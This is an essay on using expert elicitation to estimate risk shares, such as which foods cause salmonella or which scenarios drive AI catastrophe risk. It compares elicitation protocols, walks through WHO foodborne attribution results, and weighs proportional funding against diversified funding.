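# Expert Estimates of Risk Shares and Their Use in Allocating Safety Resources

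## What a risk share is and how experts are asked for one

A risk share is the part of a total harm, or of the probability of a catastrophe, that someone attributes to one cause. A food agency can use risk shares to decide which foods its inspectors should prioritize. A funder of work on catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, can use them to decide how to divide its budget among those risks. Statisticians can calculate the shares from good records, but such records often do not exist. The usual alternative is expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts and recording how unsure they are.

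Food safety is one field where records fall short. Hoffmann, Fischbeck and colleagues (2006) explain in *Eliciting Information on Uncertainty from Heterogeneous Expert Panels* that by the time anyone reports a case of food poisoning, there is often no contaminated food left to test because the patient has eaten it. Investigators do trace outbreaks, but isolated cases outnumber outbreak cases by at least ten to one, and the same foods may not cause both. So Hoffmann and colleagues mailed worksheets to specialists across the United States and asked them to divide the illnesses caused by each of 11 pathogens among 11 kinds of food.

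Experts who fill in the same worksheet often give very different numbers, and whoever holds the safety budget must decide how to respond. That decision depends a good deal on what the numbers measure.

### Three quantities that look alike

Of the people in a country who fall ill with salmonella each year, some fraction caught it from poultry. That fraction is a share in the plainest sense, a count divided by a larger count, and it has a true value whether or not anyone can determine it. In food safety, estimating such fractions is called source attribution. Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues (2026), in *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*, define it as determining the proportion of human cases that come from contaminated food and from particular food groups.

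A scenario's risk share is the conditional probability that, if the catastrophe occurs by 2100, this scenario and none of the others will have caused it. Experts have to estimate this probability because the catastrophe has not happened, so there are no past cases to count. An expert who answers 30% thinks the scenario has a 30% chance of being the cause if the catastrophe happens, not that it would do 30% of the damage.

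Shares of this kind say nothing about how likely the catastrophe is. To get from a share to a risk one needs a second number:

**absolute probability of a scenario = probability of catastrophe × share of that scenario**

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a scenario's share is 30%, the scenario has a 3% chance of happening. Leaving out the overall chance of catastrophe can reverse a comparison between experts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% and gives 60% of it to deliberate misuse, while another puts the chance at 20% and gives misuse 15%. The first expert gives misuse four times the share but a lower chance of causing a catastrophe (1.2% against 3%).

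The same multiplication works on observed harm. *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden* sets out the WHO's method for measuring the toll of unsafe food, in which analysts multiply the cases and deaths from a disease by the proportion that is foodborne. Since neither factor is known exactly, they draw many random values for each and multiply them in pairs, so the result reflects the uncertainty in both.

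Risk modellers also multiply conditional probabilities when they build a scenario up from its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that does this: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm follows if they do. None of these factors is a share of the risk; to get a share, the modeller has to calculate the product for every scenario, without overlaps, and divide one result by the total.

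The words "without overlaps" are needed because many published risk numbers overlap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, a government document that places threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. Each threat has its own likelihood. Two threats can strike in the same year, and one can set off another, so their probabilities need not add up to any particular total, and a sum of 140% may be correct.

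Dividing each entry in a list like that by the total does not settle how to count a disaster with more than one cause. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a disaster that involves an engineered pathogen and a 6% chance of one that involves AI, and that both figures include a 4% chance of a single disaster that involves both. The chance of any disaster is then 8% (6 + 6 − 4). Dividing each 6 by 12 gives an even split, but half of that 8% belongs to both causes, and the probabilities alone don't determine which cause's budget should cover it. Whoever writes the question has to include a rule for assigning such disasters before any expert sees it.

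### Preparing the question

The question "How much salmonella comes from chicken?" is too vague for an expert panel because it doesn't specify the country, the year, whether deaths count for more than mild illness, or at what point between farm and plate to attribute the infection. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise specifying time, place and units of measurement, and having at least two subject experts, preferably from outside the panel, review the draft questions. Hoffmann and colleagues asked for the percentage of US foodborne cases "in a typical year", which keeps one unusual outbreak from dominating the answers. A question about a catastrophe also needs a deadline and a threshold for what counts as one.

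The least obvious of these choices is which point on the route of transmission a case is attributed to. Two experts who agree on every fact will give different shares if they choose different points. For example, if someone catches norovirus from food that waste water contaminated at an earlier stage, the case could be attributed to food or to water. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, told their experts to attribute each case to the point of exposure, so this case counts as food. Pires and colleagues, in the WHO's newer study, told experts to consider contamination only up to the moment when the food enters the kitchen, so germs a cook spreads from one dish to another no longer count towards the food route.

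For the answers to add up to 100%, the categories in the list of causes must not overlap and must leave nothing out. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) states both as assumptions of the earlier WHO study. Categories can easily overlap. Hoffmann and colleagues took their food list from a consumer group's list, but dropped its category for dishes with several ingredients because it overlapped with the others. Outbreak records might put an illness from potato salad in that category, whereas a food scientist would suspect the raw egg rather than the boiled potato and could assign the case to eggs.

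An "other" category usually makes the list of causes complete by covering every cause not listed by name. Hald and colleagues kept this category in their results. Hoffmann and colleagues collected answers for it but then removed it and rescaled the rest to total 100%, so a food given 50% when "other" had 5% would end up with 52.6%. The length of the list and how finely it divides the causes can affect experts' answers.

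### Choosing and training the panel

Publication records are a poor way to choose experts for this purpose because they can miss people with practical experience. Hoffmann and colleagues asked twelve leading figures in food safety to review their list of candidates, which mainly added state epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks but would have failed a publication test. Hald and colleagues worried that such a test would also exclude field workers in developing countries. They recruited by "snowball sampling", in which each person they contacted could nominate others, and then screened the nominees on background, experience and conflicts of interest.

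Hemming and colleagues conclude from the evidence that age, experience, publications and reputation are all poor predictors of who will give good estimates. They say the best predictor is past performance on closely related questions, but this information is rarely available. They recommend asking 10 to 20 people with deliberately varied backgrounds. The website of SHELF, a protocol from Sheffield, also supports asking a group, because one person cannot represent the range of knowledge in a whole field.

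The panel that answers is partly self-selected, whoever draws up the list, and nobody knows what estimates the others would have given. Of the 89 people whom Hoffmann and colleagues could reach, 27 declined, mostly because they felt they lacked the expertise, and 44 returned the survey. Government and industry specialists replied at much higher rates than academics, and more than half of the final panel had spent their careers mainly in government. In the new WHO study, the organisers contacted 442 people, and 146 completed assessments.

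Training covers what a percentile is and what the questions mean, and sometimes includes practice questions on things like the weather, where the answers are soon known. Researchers disagree more about how much evidence to give the experts. Pires and colleagues gave theirs an overview of attribution studies from 2010 to 2023 and summaries of what people in each country eat. Hemming and colleagues would hold such material back until after the first answers, because people tend to anchor, or stay too close to the first number they see. Hoffmann and colleagues supplied no dossier because they wanted to know what the experts already believed. A shared dossier fills gaps in the experts' knowledge, but it may also account for some of their agreement.

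### Filling in the worksheet

In this invented worksheet, one expert estimates what percentage of a country's foodborne salmonella cases comes from each kind of food in a typical year.

| Food | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Best estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Eggs | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Fresh produce | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Beef | 3% | 10% | 20% |
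| Other | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| **Total** | **48%** | **100%** | **170%** |

A percentile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. This expert sees a 5% chance that poultry's true share is under 30% and a 95% chance that it is under 70%, and so a 90% chance that it is between the two. The width of that range, 40 percentage points, is the expert's individual uncertainty about poultry.

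The best estimates must add up to 100% because together they describe one possible state of the world, in which every case has exactly one source. The low estimates don't have to add up to 100% because they can't all be true at once. If poultry causes only 30% of cases, other foods must account for the missing 20 points, so they can't all be at their low values too. Similarly, the high estimates can't all be true at once. An expert who forced the low estimates to add up to 100% would have to raise them until hardly any uncertainty was left.

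Hald and colleagues point out that an expert's best estimates have to sum to 100% only if they are means (averages of the possible values, weighted by probability) rather than medians (50th percentiles). In an extreme case, an expert might be convinced that one of three foods causes every case of some illness but have no idea which. Each food then has a two-in-three chance of a 0% share and a one-in-three chance of a 100% share. The three means are 33.3% each and sum to 100%, but the three medians are all zero.

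Real answers are seldom so lopsided. Hald and colleagues asked experts for medians, and any expert whose medians summed to less than 90% or more than 110% had to review them. They then used a computer program to make the final figures add up to 100%. For each route of infection, the program drew 10,000 random values from the panel's combined estimate, then divided each value by the sum across all routes in that draw. For example, a draw of 60, 25, 20, 10 and 10, which sums to 125, would become 48, 20, 16, 8 and 8.

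Studies differ on what a "best estimate" is. Both WHO teams asked for medians, Murray and colleagues take the best estimate to be the mode (the single most likely value), and Hemming and colleagues leave the term undefined. The difference hardly matters when an expert's belief is roughly symmetrical, but an unlikely but conceivable cause has a small share with a long upper tail, so the mean can be several times the median.

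The order of the columns also matters, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The standard remedy is to ask for the low and high values first, so that experts think about extremes before they settle on a best estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues asked for best estimates first, because they judged that producing ranges and then a set of best estimates that sums to 100% would be hard enough to make people give up. In their survey, 94% of the completed sheets satisfied the adding-up rule, and only 5 of 4,488 ranges were illogical. These figures show that the experts understood the form, but they don't measure whether the estimates were accurate.

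Hemming and colleagues use a different device against narrow ranges. They let experts choose the bounds and then ask how sure they are that the truth lies inside. The analyst stretches or shrinks everyone's range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, by moving each bound in proportion:

**standardised low = best − (best − low) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)**

and likewise upwards for the high bound. An expert who says 50%, with a range of 40% to 60%, and is only half sure of that range would appear on the 80% scale with a range of 34% to 66%. According to Hemming and colleagues, earlier experiments found less overconfidence when people had to state their own level of confidence in this way.

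The outer columns are harder to interpret for catastrophes. A range around poultry's share expresses uncertainty about a fact, but a scenario's share of a possible catastrophe is already a degree of belief, so a range around it expresses a belief about a belief. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest, and a best guess, but not for a confidence level. Such a range helps show how firmly an expert holds a view, but nobody can later check it against a count of cases to see whether it was too narrow.

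### Reasons, feedback and four ways of combining the answers

Suppose five experts estimate poultry's share of the risk at 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 90%. The median is 50%, and the mean is 54% because the 90% pulls it up. The distance between experts' best estimates is called the spread. A common measure of it is the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers. Here the band runs from 45% to 55%, so the interquartile range is 10 points, and it would still be 10 if the highest answer were 60%. Spread is separate from individual uncertainty, because five experts can each be nearly certain and still contradict one another.

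Experts usually disagree partly because they interpret the question differently, and their written reasons help to reveal this. Hemming and colleagues describe a panel that estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one expert expected 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer was so high that it raised the group mean to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their figures and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, likewise report that a feedback round cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the estimates. Pires and colleagues required only experts with outlying answers to justify them, and allowed them to revise. The WHO decided, on the advice of its specialist task forces, whether to exclude an answer for lack of expertise.

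Organisers usually start from an existing protocol. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares the standard ones for use in health care. Four of them come up often, and they differ mainly in how much the experts interact and in who combines their answers into one, a step called aggregation.

In a Delphi study, experts answer individually over several rounds, without talking to each other. After each round, they receive a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. In the classic form, the rounds continue until the answers converge, but there is no standard threshold for convergence. Soares and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority stops after a set number of rounds and combines the answers with an averaging formula.

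Hemming and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which adds discussion among the experts. They first answer in private, then see everyone's estimates under code names and discuss them with a facilitator's help, then answer again in private. The discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and the analyst averages their second answers. Murray and colleagues use this protocol in AI risk to estimate the separate steps of a cyber attack.

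The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, also begins with private answers, but the group itself then produces the final answer. Experts meet, preferably in one room, and a facilitator leads them towards a joint estimate. If they cannot agree, the facilitator asks what a rational and impartial observer would conclude after listening to them all.

Cooke's classical model, which both WHO studies used, needs no contact between experts. Each expert also answers calibration questions whose answers the study team knows or will learn, but the expert does not know. Experts whose ranges reliably contain the correct answers without being uselessly wide get more weight in the combined estimate. The model appealed to the WHO partly because, according to Aspinall and colleagues, the experts were too scattered around the world for the panels to meet.

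| Protocol | What experts see of one another | Who combines the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | A summary of the group's answers between rounds | The experts, by converging; in newer versions, an analyst |
| IDEA | Everyone's first answers under code names, then a discussion | An analyst, usually by a simple average |
| SHELF | Everyone's first answers, then a discussion led by a facilitator | The group, by agreement |
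| Cooke's classical model | Nothing, as a rule | An analyst, with weights from the calibration questions |

Soares and colleagues find little or no empirical evidence for preferring one of these designs to another, so the choice tends to depend on time, money and purpose. Purpose should matter most to someone dividing a budget. A group that has to agree will usually report a narrower range than its members held separately, and Soares and colleagues warn that this narrowing can be artificial. They consider consensus methods less suitable for deciding what further research to commission, because the decision-maker then also needs to see how the experts differ. The answers can also be left uncombined. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, treated the range of opinion as a result in its own right. Hemming and colleagues do average the answers, but they still recommend publishing each expert's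 final estimate next to the group's.

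## The case for funding risks in proportion to their estimated shares

People who favour funding risks in proportion to their estimated shares argue that officials have to divide a safety budget even when nobody knows for certain what causes the harm. If experts on average attribute half of a country's salmonella to poultry, then on this view poultry should get about half of the money for preventing salmonella, no matter how unsure the experts are or how much they disagree. Officials who ignored the estimate would still be relying on guesses. They might copy last year's split, for example, and nobody could correct the assumptions behind it because nobody would have written them down.

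Risk managers already follow a similar principle. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the international standard ISO 31000 as advice to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The WHO wants shares for a similar purpose. According to Pires and colleagues, source attribution helps governments allocate resources where they will do most for public health and later monitor whether their measures worked.

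Hoffmann, Fischbeck and Krupnick (2007), in *Using Expert Elicitation to Attribute Foodborne Illness to Food Consumption*, put the case to American officials at a public meeting of the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects the country's meat and poultry. They argued that expert estimates could better inform risk-based decisions, since outbreak records were incomplete and experts had relevant knowledge and experience. They multiplied the average shares from their survey of 44 specialists by existing estimates of how many people each pathogen makes ill. Of the 121 possible pathogen-food pairs, 15 accounted for 90% of foodborne illnesses and 22 for 90% of deaths. If that is roughly right, an agency that spread its effort evenly over all the pairs would devote almost nine-tenths of it to pairs that cause only a tenth of the illnesses.

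They opened their presentation with the condition that officials should know what decision an attribution is for. One can attribute illness to pathogens, foods or steps in production, and mixing these purposes leads to inconsistent categories. A share for poultry helps an agency divide money between poultry and eggs, but it doesn't help it decide whether to station an inspector in the slaughterhouse or the packing plant.

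### The shares from the WHO's 2026 study

The WHO's new attribution study shows how a large elicitation can give a budget-holder estimates of each source's share of disease. In it, 146 experts provided 1,463 assessments of 29 hazards (viruses, bacteria, parasites and one chemical, lead) in 17 subregions covering all 194 member states. The experts divided the cases of each disease among six routes: food, water, animals, other people, soil and everything else. They then divided the food route among 14 kinds of food. Analysts combined the answers for each hazard and subregion, giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

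Food was the main route for 13 of the 29 hazards, accounting for more than half of the cases of each. The table gives some of Pires and colleagues' results. Each range runs from the lowest subregional average estimate to the highest, so it shows how much the shares differ around the world, not how unsure the experts were.

| Hazard | Share of cases caught from food | Leading foods, as shares of the food route |
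|---|---|---|
| Salmonella (non-typhoidal) | 59–74% | Poultry 22–43%, pig meat 8–37%, eggs 15–29% |
| Campylobacter | 45–71% | Poultry 36–74%, dairy 5–28%, beef 9–12% |
| Shiga toxin-producing E. coli | 32–73% | Beef 15–55%, dairy 10–24%, vegetables 2–24% |
| Hepatitis A virus | 28–53% | Plant foods 63–74% |
| Norovirus | 19–45% | Shellfish 22–60%, plant foods about 30–40% |
| Rotavirus | 1–17% | Plant foods 25–85% |
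| Listeria | 100% (assumed) | Dairy 22–57%, vegetables 12–41% |

A food's share of all cases is the product of the percentages in the row. If 60% of a subregion's campylobacter cases come from food, and half of those come from poultry, then poultry causes 30% of all cases. A ministry that read only the last column would put poultry's share at 50% and overestimate the value of its poultry programme.

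Some shares vary so much between places that a single global budget rule would make little sense. Food causes between 1% and 77% of paratyphoid fever, depending on the subregion. For lead, the experts put food's share at 46–59% in the South-East Asia region but at 7–30% elsewhere. Pires and colleagues think some of this variation is real and some comes from patchy data and small panels.

The panels were often very small. Nane, Hald and colleagues (2026) describe the whole elicitation in *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026*. It covered 40 hazards and used assessments from 160 experts. They wanted at least four experts for every combination of hazard and subregion, but only 213 of the 632 combinations, about a third, had four of their own. For most of the others, the analysts merged assessments from neighbouring subregions.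 For 64, they used assessments from subregions in other parts of the world with similar incomes. Merging usually added assessments from a richer neighbour, since richer subregions had more experts. Even then, 150 of the 505 distinct panels had just four members.

Countries with good surveillance can often work out shares from their own data, and Pires and colleagues say analysts generally prefer to do that. Poorer countries depend on elicited shares, and theirs are more likely to rest on the judgments of a few people, some of whom were describing a neighboring country. A supporter of proportional funding can reply that these countries have to divide their budgets anyway, and that a borrowed estimate is better than none. That seems to justify using the estimate until a better one is available, but not treating it as a measurement.

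### What the reviewers changed

Explicit estimates are useful partly because other people can find the mistakes in them. The WHO had three task forces of specialists, on gut infections, parasites and chemicals, check the preliminary shares for results that were biologically implausible or inconsistent with known epidemiology, and they found several.

The experts' estimates for *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that people can catch from food or soil, contradicted the parasite's life cycle. The WHO replaced them with older expert estimates, taken from publications that reported its previous elicitation. For *Echinococcus multilocularis*, a tapeworm, the experts' estimates contradicted observed data, so the WHO used a systematic review instead. The review put food's share at between 4% and 58% in the subregions where the tapeworm is endemic, but did not break that share down by type of food.

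In other cases the experts couldn't give estimates as detailed as the question required. For *Trichinella*, a worm that people get from meat, they couldn't reliably distinguish between kinds of meat as sources, so the WHO assigned the whole share to "meat". It also merged vegetables with fruit and nuts into "fresh produce" for three parasites that cause diarrhoea, *Cryptosporidium*, *Cyclospora* and *Giardia*. A budget-holder therefore can't use the study to decide whether to inspect lettuce or berries for these parasites, though leaving out separate estimates is arguably more useful than inventing them.

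The reviewers' judgments didn't always stand. Before the elicitation, the task forces had marked some routes as impossible or nearly so, but experts could overrule them. Nane and colleagues describe two disputes over diseases that the WHO had assumed to be entirely foodborne. For the form of tuberculosis that people catch from cattle, experts insisted on other routes and explained why. The task force accepted their reasons, and food's share ended up between 19% and 82%. Experts also argued for other routes for listeria, but the task force rejected their reasons and the share stayed at 100%.

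So the published shares come from both the experts and the people who checked their estimates. Nane and colleagues also report the results without the task forces' exclusions, so outsiders can see what the checking changed. I would not hold the corrections against the method because, as its defenders can point out, nobody could have corrected an unwritten assumption.

However, the checking worked only where reviewers knew something that didn't come from the panel, such as how a parasite reproduces. Where nobody has such knowledge, as with the causes of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, reviewers can approve a wrong share as easily as a right one.

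### Comparison with 2015 and with outbreak records

The WHO published its first global shares in 2015, using 72 experts' estimates for 24 hazards. For the hazards that both studies covered, food's share was higher in 148 combinations of hazard and subregion and lower in 120. Pires and colleagues suggest that the shares changed because water and sanitation have improved in some regions, farming and food markets are different, and doctors diagnose some diseases better.

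A risk's share can fall because a programme to reduce it is working, and proportional funding could then take money away from that programme. Suppose water causes 60 cases of an illness and food causes 40. If new pipes cut the water cases to 20, food's share rises from 40% to 67%, although food makes as many people ill as before. A ministry that followed the new shares would move money from water to food, possibly including the money that keeps the pipes clean.

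The change could also have come from differences between the studies. Most of the 2026 experts hadn't taken part in 2015, the subregions' boundaries had changed, and the 2026 team tailored its test questions more closely to each region, which affects how much weight each expert gets. The comparison can't separate these effects from real changes in how people fall ill.

Agreement between the studies is also hard to interpret. Nane and colleagues showed the 2026 experts plots of the 2015 estimates, recalculated for the new subregions, and asked whether anything had happened since to alter them. This was a sensible way to get experts thinking about change, but it meant the second panel's answers weren't independent of the first panel's.

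A comparison with published national studies has the same problem. For 25 pathogens with country-specific estimates, Pires and colleagues found that the sources generally ranked in a similar order in their regional shares and in the published estimates. The published estimates came from the same review that had supplied the experts' background reading. The similar rankings show that the experts didn't stray far from the literature, which is some reassurance, but they are weak evidence that either the experts or the literature is correct.

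Outbreak records offer a more independent check, with mixed results. In the subregion that includes the United States and Canada, the experts attributed a fairly small share of Shiga toxin-producing E. coli infections to vegetables, but American outbreak investigations have identified vegetable row crops as an important source. Pires and colleagues note that the foods that cause outbreaks may differ from those that cause isolated cases, so both findings could be true.

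Hoffmann and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2007. Their survey and the outbreak records agreed on the top two causes of foodborne illness in the United States, norovirus in produce and norovirus in seafood, but disagreed sharply about campylobacter. One ranked campylobacter in poultry third and left campylobacter in produce out of the top 15, while the other did the reverse. An agency that followed one ranking would fund a large programme for a risk that would get almost nothing under the other. Proportional funding makes the consequences of choosing a ranking visible, but it doesn't settle which one to use.

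### From shares of cases to shares of harm

A share of cases isn't yet a share of harm, because some diseases are much worse than others. Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026), in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden of 42 foodborne*, take the next step. They measure harm in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs, which add the years of life that people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by how severe it is. For most infections, they multiply the total burden of the disease by the share caught from food. A second multiplication then gives the burden from one food:

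**burden from one food = foodborne burden × that food's share of the food route**

Lake and colleagues estimate that the 42 hazards in their study caused 2.56 billion illnesses in 2021. They attribute about a third of these, 866 million, to food (95% uncertainty interval 680 million to 1.09 billion). The foodborne cases caused 1.52 million deaths and 57.1 million DALYs (39.4 to 81.1 million). Campylobacter alone accounts for 148 million of the foodborne illnesses. Poultry's share of foodborne Campylobacter illnesses is between 36% and 74% in every subregion, so if these shares are right, poultry causes about 53 to 110 million of them.

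The choice of unit can reverse the order of priorities. Food causes about six times as many campylobacter illnesses as salmonella illnesses (148 million against 23.5 million), but salmonella causes more DALYs (3.58 million against 2.15 million). A budget in proportion to illnesses would therefore favour campylobacter by six to one, while one in proportion to DALYs would favour salmonella by five to three. Both budgets use the same expert shares but differ in how much weight they give a death relative to a week of diarrhoea, which microbiologists cannot settle.

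Chemicals cause 0.7% of foodborne illnesses but 73% of the deaths, mostly through heart disease and strokes from long exposure to arsenic and lead. Arsenic accounts for 15.4 million DALYs and lead for 11.2 million, together 47% of the foodborne burden. The WHO's 2015 estimates left both out, so anyone who divided a food safety budget strictly by those figures would have spent nothing on what now look like the two largest problems.

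Strict proportionality would now give them nearly half of the money, and a fifth of the total would go to lead, whose uncertainty interval runs from slightly below zero to 26.5 million DALYs. Lake and colleagues don't recommend this. They say it remains important to manage microbes through well-understood measures, such as pasteurising milk and interrupting the life cycles of parasites. Their reason concerns how much harm the next million would prevent rather than the size of the burden.

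### When proportional funding is the best rule

The amount by which a risk falls for a given amount of added effort is called its tractability. A little algebra shows how it should combine with a risk's share. Suppose that spending an amount *x* on a risk with share *s* and tractability *k* yields a benefit of:

**benefit = s × k × ln(x)**

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so the formula describes diminishing returns. Each doubling of the money spent on a risk adds the same benefit, so going from 1 million to 2 million helps as much as going from 10 million to 20 million.

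The value of one more pound spent on the risk is the slope of that curve, s × k ÷ x. In the best possible budget, one more pound must be worth the same on every risk. If it were worth more on eggs than on poultry, moving a pound from poultry to eggs would do some good, and the budget wouldn't have been the best one. So s × k ÷ x must be equal for all risks, which means that *x* has to be proportional to s × k. For a total budget *B*:

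**spending on a risk = B × (s × k for that risk) ÷ (sum of s × k over all risks)**

If all risks are equally tractable, each should get exactly its share of the budget. If they aren't, a budget based on shares alone is wrong. For example, if two risks have shares of 60% and 40% and the second is three times as tractable, multiplying share by relative tractability gives 0.6 and 1.2, so the second risk should get two-thirds of the money.

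In the example, a funder who ignored differences in tractability and followed the shares alone would do as much good as one who divided a 13% smaller budget in the best way. With a tenfold difference in tractability, the loss would be equivalent to 38% of the budget. The first figure gives some support to proportional funding, because it suggests that moderate differences in tractability do limited damage. However, the shares contain no information about whether differences are usually moderate.

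Shares don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, but under the formula they can still be enough to divide a budget, because multiplying every benefit by the overall probability of catastrophe doesn't change the best split. That probability does matter for how large the budget should be.

Disagreement among experts also doesn't affect the allocation, because the benefit is a straight-line function of *s* and its expected value depends only on the average share. Suppose every expert on one panel gives a risk a 30% share, while on another panel half the experts give a second risk 10% and the other half give it 50%. Both risks have an average share of 30%, so they should get the same funding if they are equally tractable. The proportional view therefore averages the estimates even when they differ widely. This assumes that the average is a fair summary of what the experts know, that tractability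 doesn't depend on which of them is right, and that the funder cares only about the expected benefit. A funder who rejects any of these assumptions has a reason to treat the second risk differently.

One can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the estimate implicit in any budget. An agency that spends 70% of its money on meat and 30% on produce is acting as if s × k for meat were 7/3 of the value for produce. If its officials think the two are equally tractable, their budget implies that meat causes 70% of the harm. They can compare that figure with the experts' estimate and either defend the difference or change the budget.

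In practice, the rule requires *x* to include what everyone spends on the risk. If two equally tractable risks have equal shares, and other funders already spend 90 million on one and 10 million on the other, a newcomer with 20 million should give all of it to the second. A funder who splits the 20 million evenly has applied the rule to their own budget instead of to everyone's combined spending.

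The other condition is that returns are logarithmic. If returns didn't diminish, the best budget would put everything on the risk with the highest s × k. If each million instead removed a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, say 18%, the best plan for two equally tractable risks with shares of 80% and 20% would be to spend on the larger one until it matched the smaller, which takes about 7 million, and then divide the rest equally. A budget of 5 million would all go to the larger risk, one of 10 million would split 85 to 15, and one of 30 million would split 62 to 38. Proportional funding is a reasonable middle course among these possibilities, but it is exactly right only when returns are logarithmic, and funders rarely know how their returns diminish.

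### Two AI risks that change places

In AI risk, the study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to measuring tractability alongside probability. In this three-round Delphi study, 272 specialists assessed 24 risks from an MIT catalogue. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars or something comparably bad. They made these estimates for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

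| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 7 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 |

These are absolute probabilities, not shares. The risks overlap, and 18 of the 24 exceed 10% in the first scenario, so the total is far above 100%. Individual risks can still be compared. Power centralisation, where AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands, has a higher estimated probability than competitive dynamics, where developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. But mitigation is estimated to reduce the probability of competitive dynamics more.

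Under the formula above, if pragmatic mitigation multiplies the effort on every risk by the same factor, the fall in each risk is proportional to s × k. Funding by the expected fall would split the money between power centralisation and competitive dynamics at about 41 to 59, compared with 52 to 48 if it were split by probability.

That second split deserves much less confidence than its arithmetic suggests. The 95% confidence intervals for the two starting probabilities (12.1–24.8% and 12.0–21.6%) overlap almost completely, so even the first ranking isn't firm. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigation scenario short because they feared a specific spending figure would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. Equal effort on every risk is an assumption of the formula, not something the experts agreed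 to.

Saeri and colleagues also warn against treating the falls in probability as a measure of tractability. The risks with the highest starting probabilities tended to fall furthest, and they give three possible reasons: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigation may already be under way, or the probabilities may have fallen further because they started higher. Their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They didn't ask directly how tractable each risk was, and they say that their study "leaves this tractability untouched".

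Headroom can't explain the difference between these two risks, though, because power centralisation started higher and fell less. Power centralisation may be less tractable, or the difference may arise because different experts rated the two risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 80 listed expertise in power centralisation against 68 in competitive dynamics. If the power centralisation experts were more sceptical about policy in general, the same gap would appear even if the two risks were equally easy to reduce.

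The experts' comments give some support to the idea that power centralisation is harder to reduce. One expert called it perhaps the most persistent risk, because the companies that develop AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits, and technical measures do little to reverse that. Saeri and colleagues conclude that such problems belong more to competition policy and labour protection than to developers' safety teams. On that reading, tractability depends on who is spending the money as well as on the risk. Given the same probabilities, a competition authority might reasonably put power centralisation first, while a foundation that funds technical research might put it near the bottom.

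## The case for spreading resources when experts disagree

A funder who averages experts' estimates may act on a number that none of them believes. If half of a panel attributes 80% of a risk to one cause and the other half attributes 20% to it, the average is 50%, which everyone on the panel thinks is wrong. People who favour spreading resources reason that both camps contain credible experts, at least one camp is badly mistaken, and the funder can't tell which. Putting the whole budget behind one camp makes all of the spending depend on that camp being right. Dividing it guarantees that some of the money goes to the right place and some to the wrong one.

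In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) illustrates the argument with an invented disease called x-pox, which infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who goes without effective treatment. Researchers know that one of two treatments works, but not which one. Giving a person both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half live. Manski writes that "one can reasonably argue for either alternative", but argues that the agency may want to split the treatments to limit how large its mistake can be.

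Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies the same thinking to climate models. Modellers usually merge the projections of many models into one, partly because the merged projection fits past climate better than the models do on average. He replies that this better fit can result from algebra alone. In the divided panel, if the true share is 80%, half the experts have a squared error of 0 and half have one of 3,600 (60 × 60), an average of 1,800. The panel's mean of 50% has a squared error of 900, so it beats the average expert even though half the experts were exactly right. Manski would rather keep every credible model and look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever of them is correct.

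Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) recommends a similar policy for different reasons. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and had to divide money among causes such as global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks. Manski's planner can't defend any particular set of probabilities, whereas Karnofsky's funder is willing to work with expected values and aims to be risk neutral, which means doing the most good on average and accepting the chance of doing none. He argues that a philanthropist whose bets all fail suffers nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

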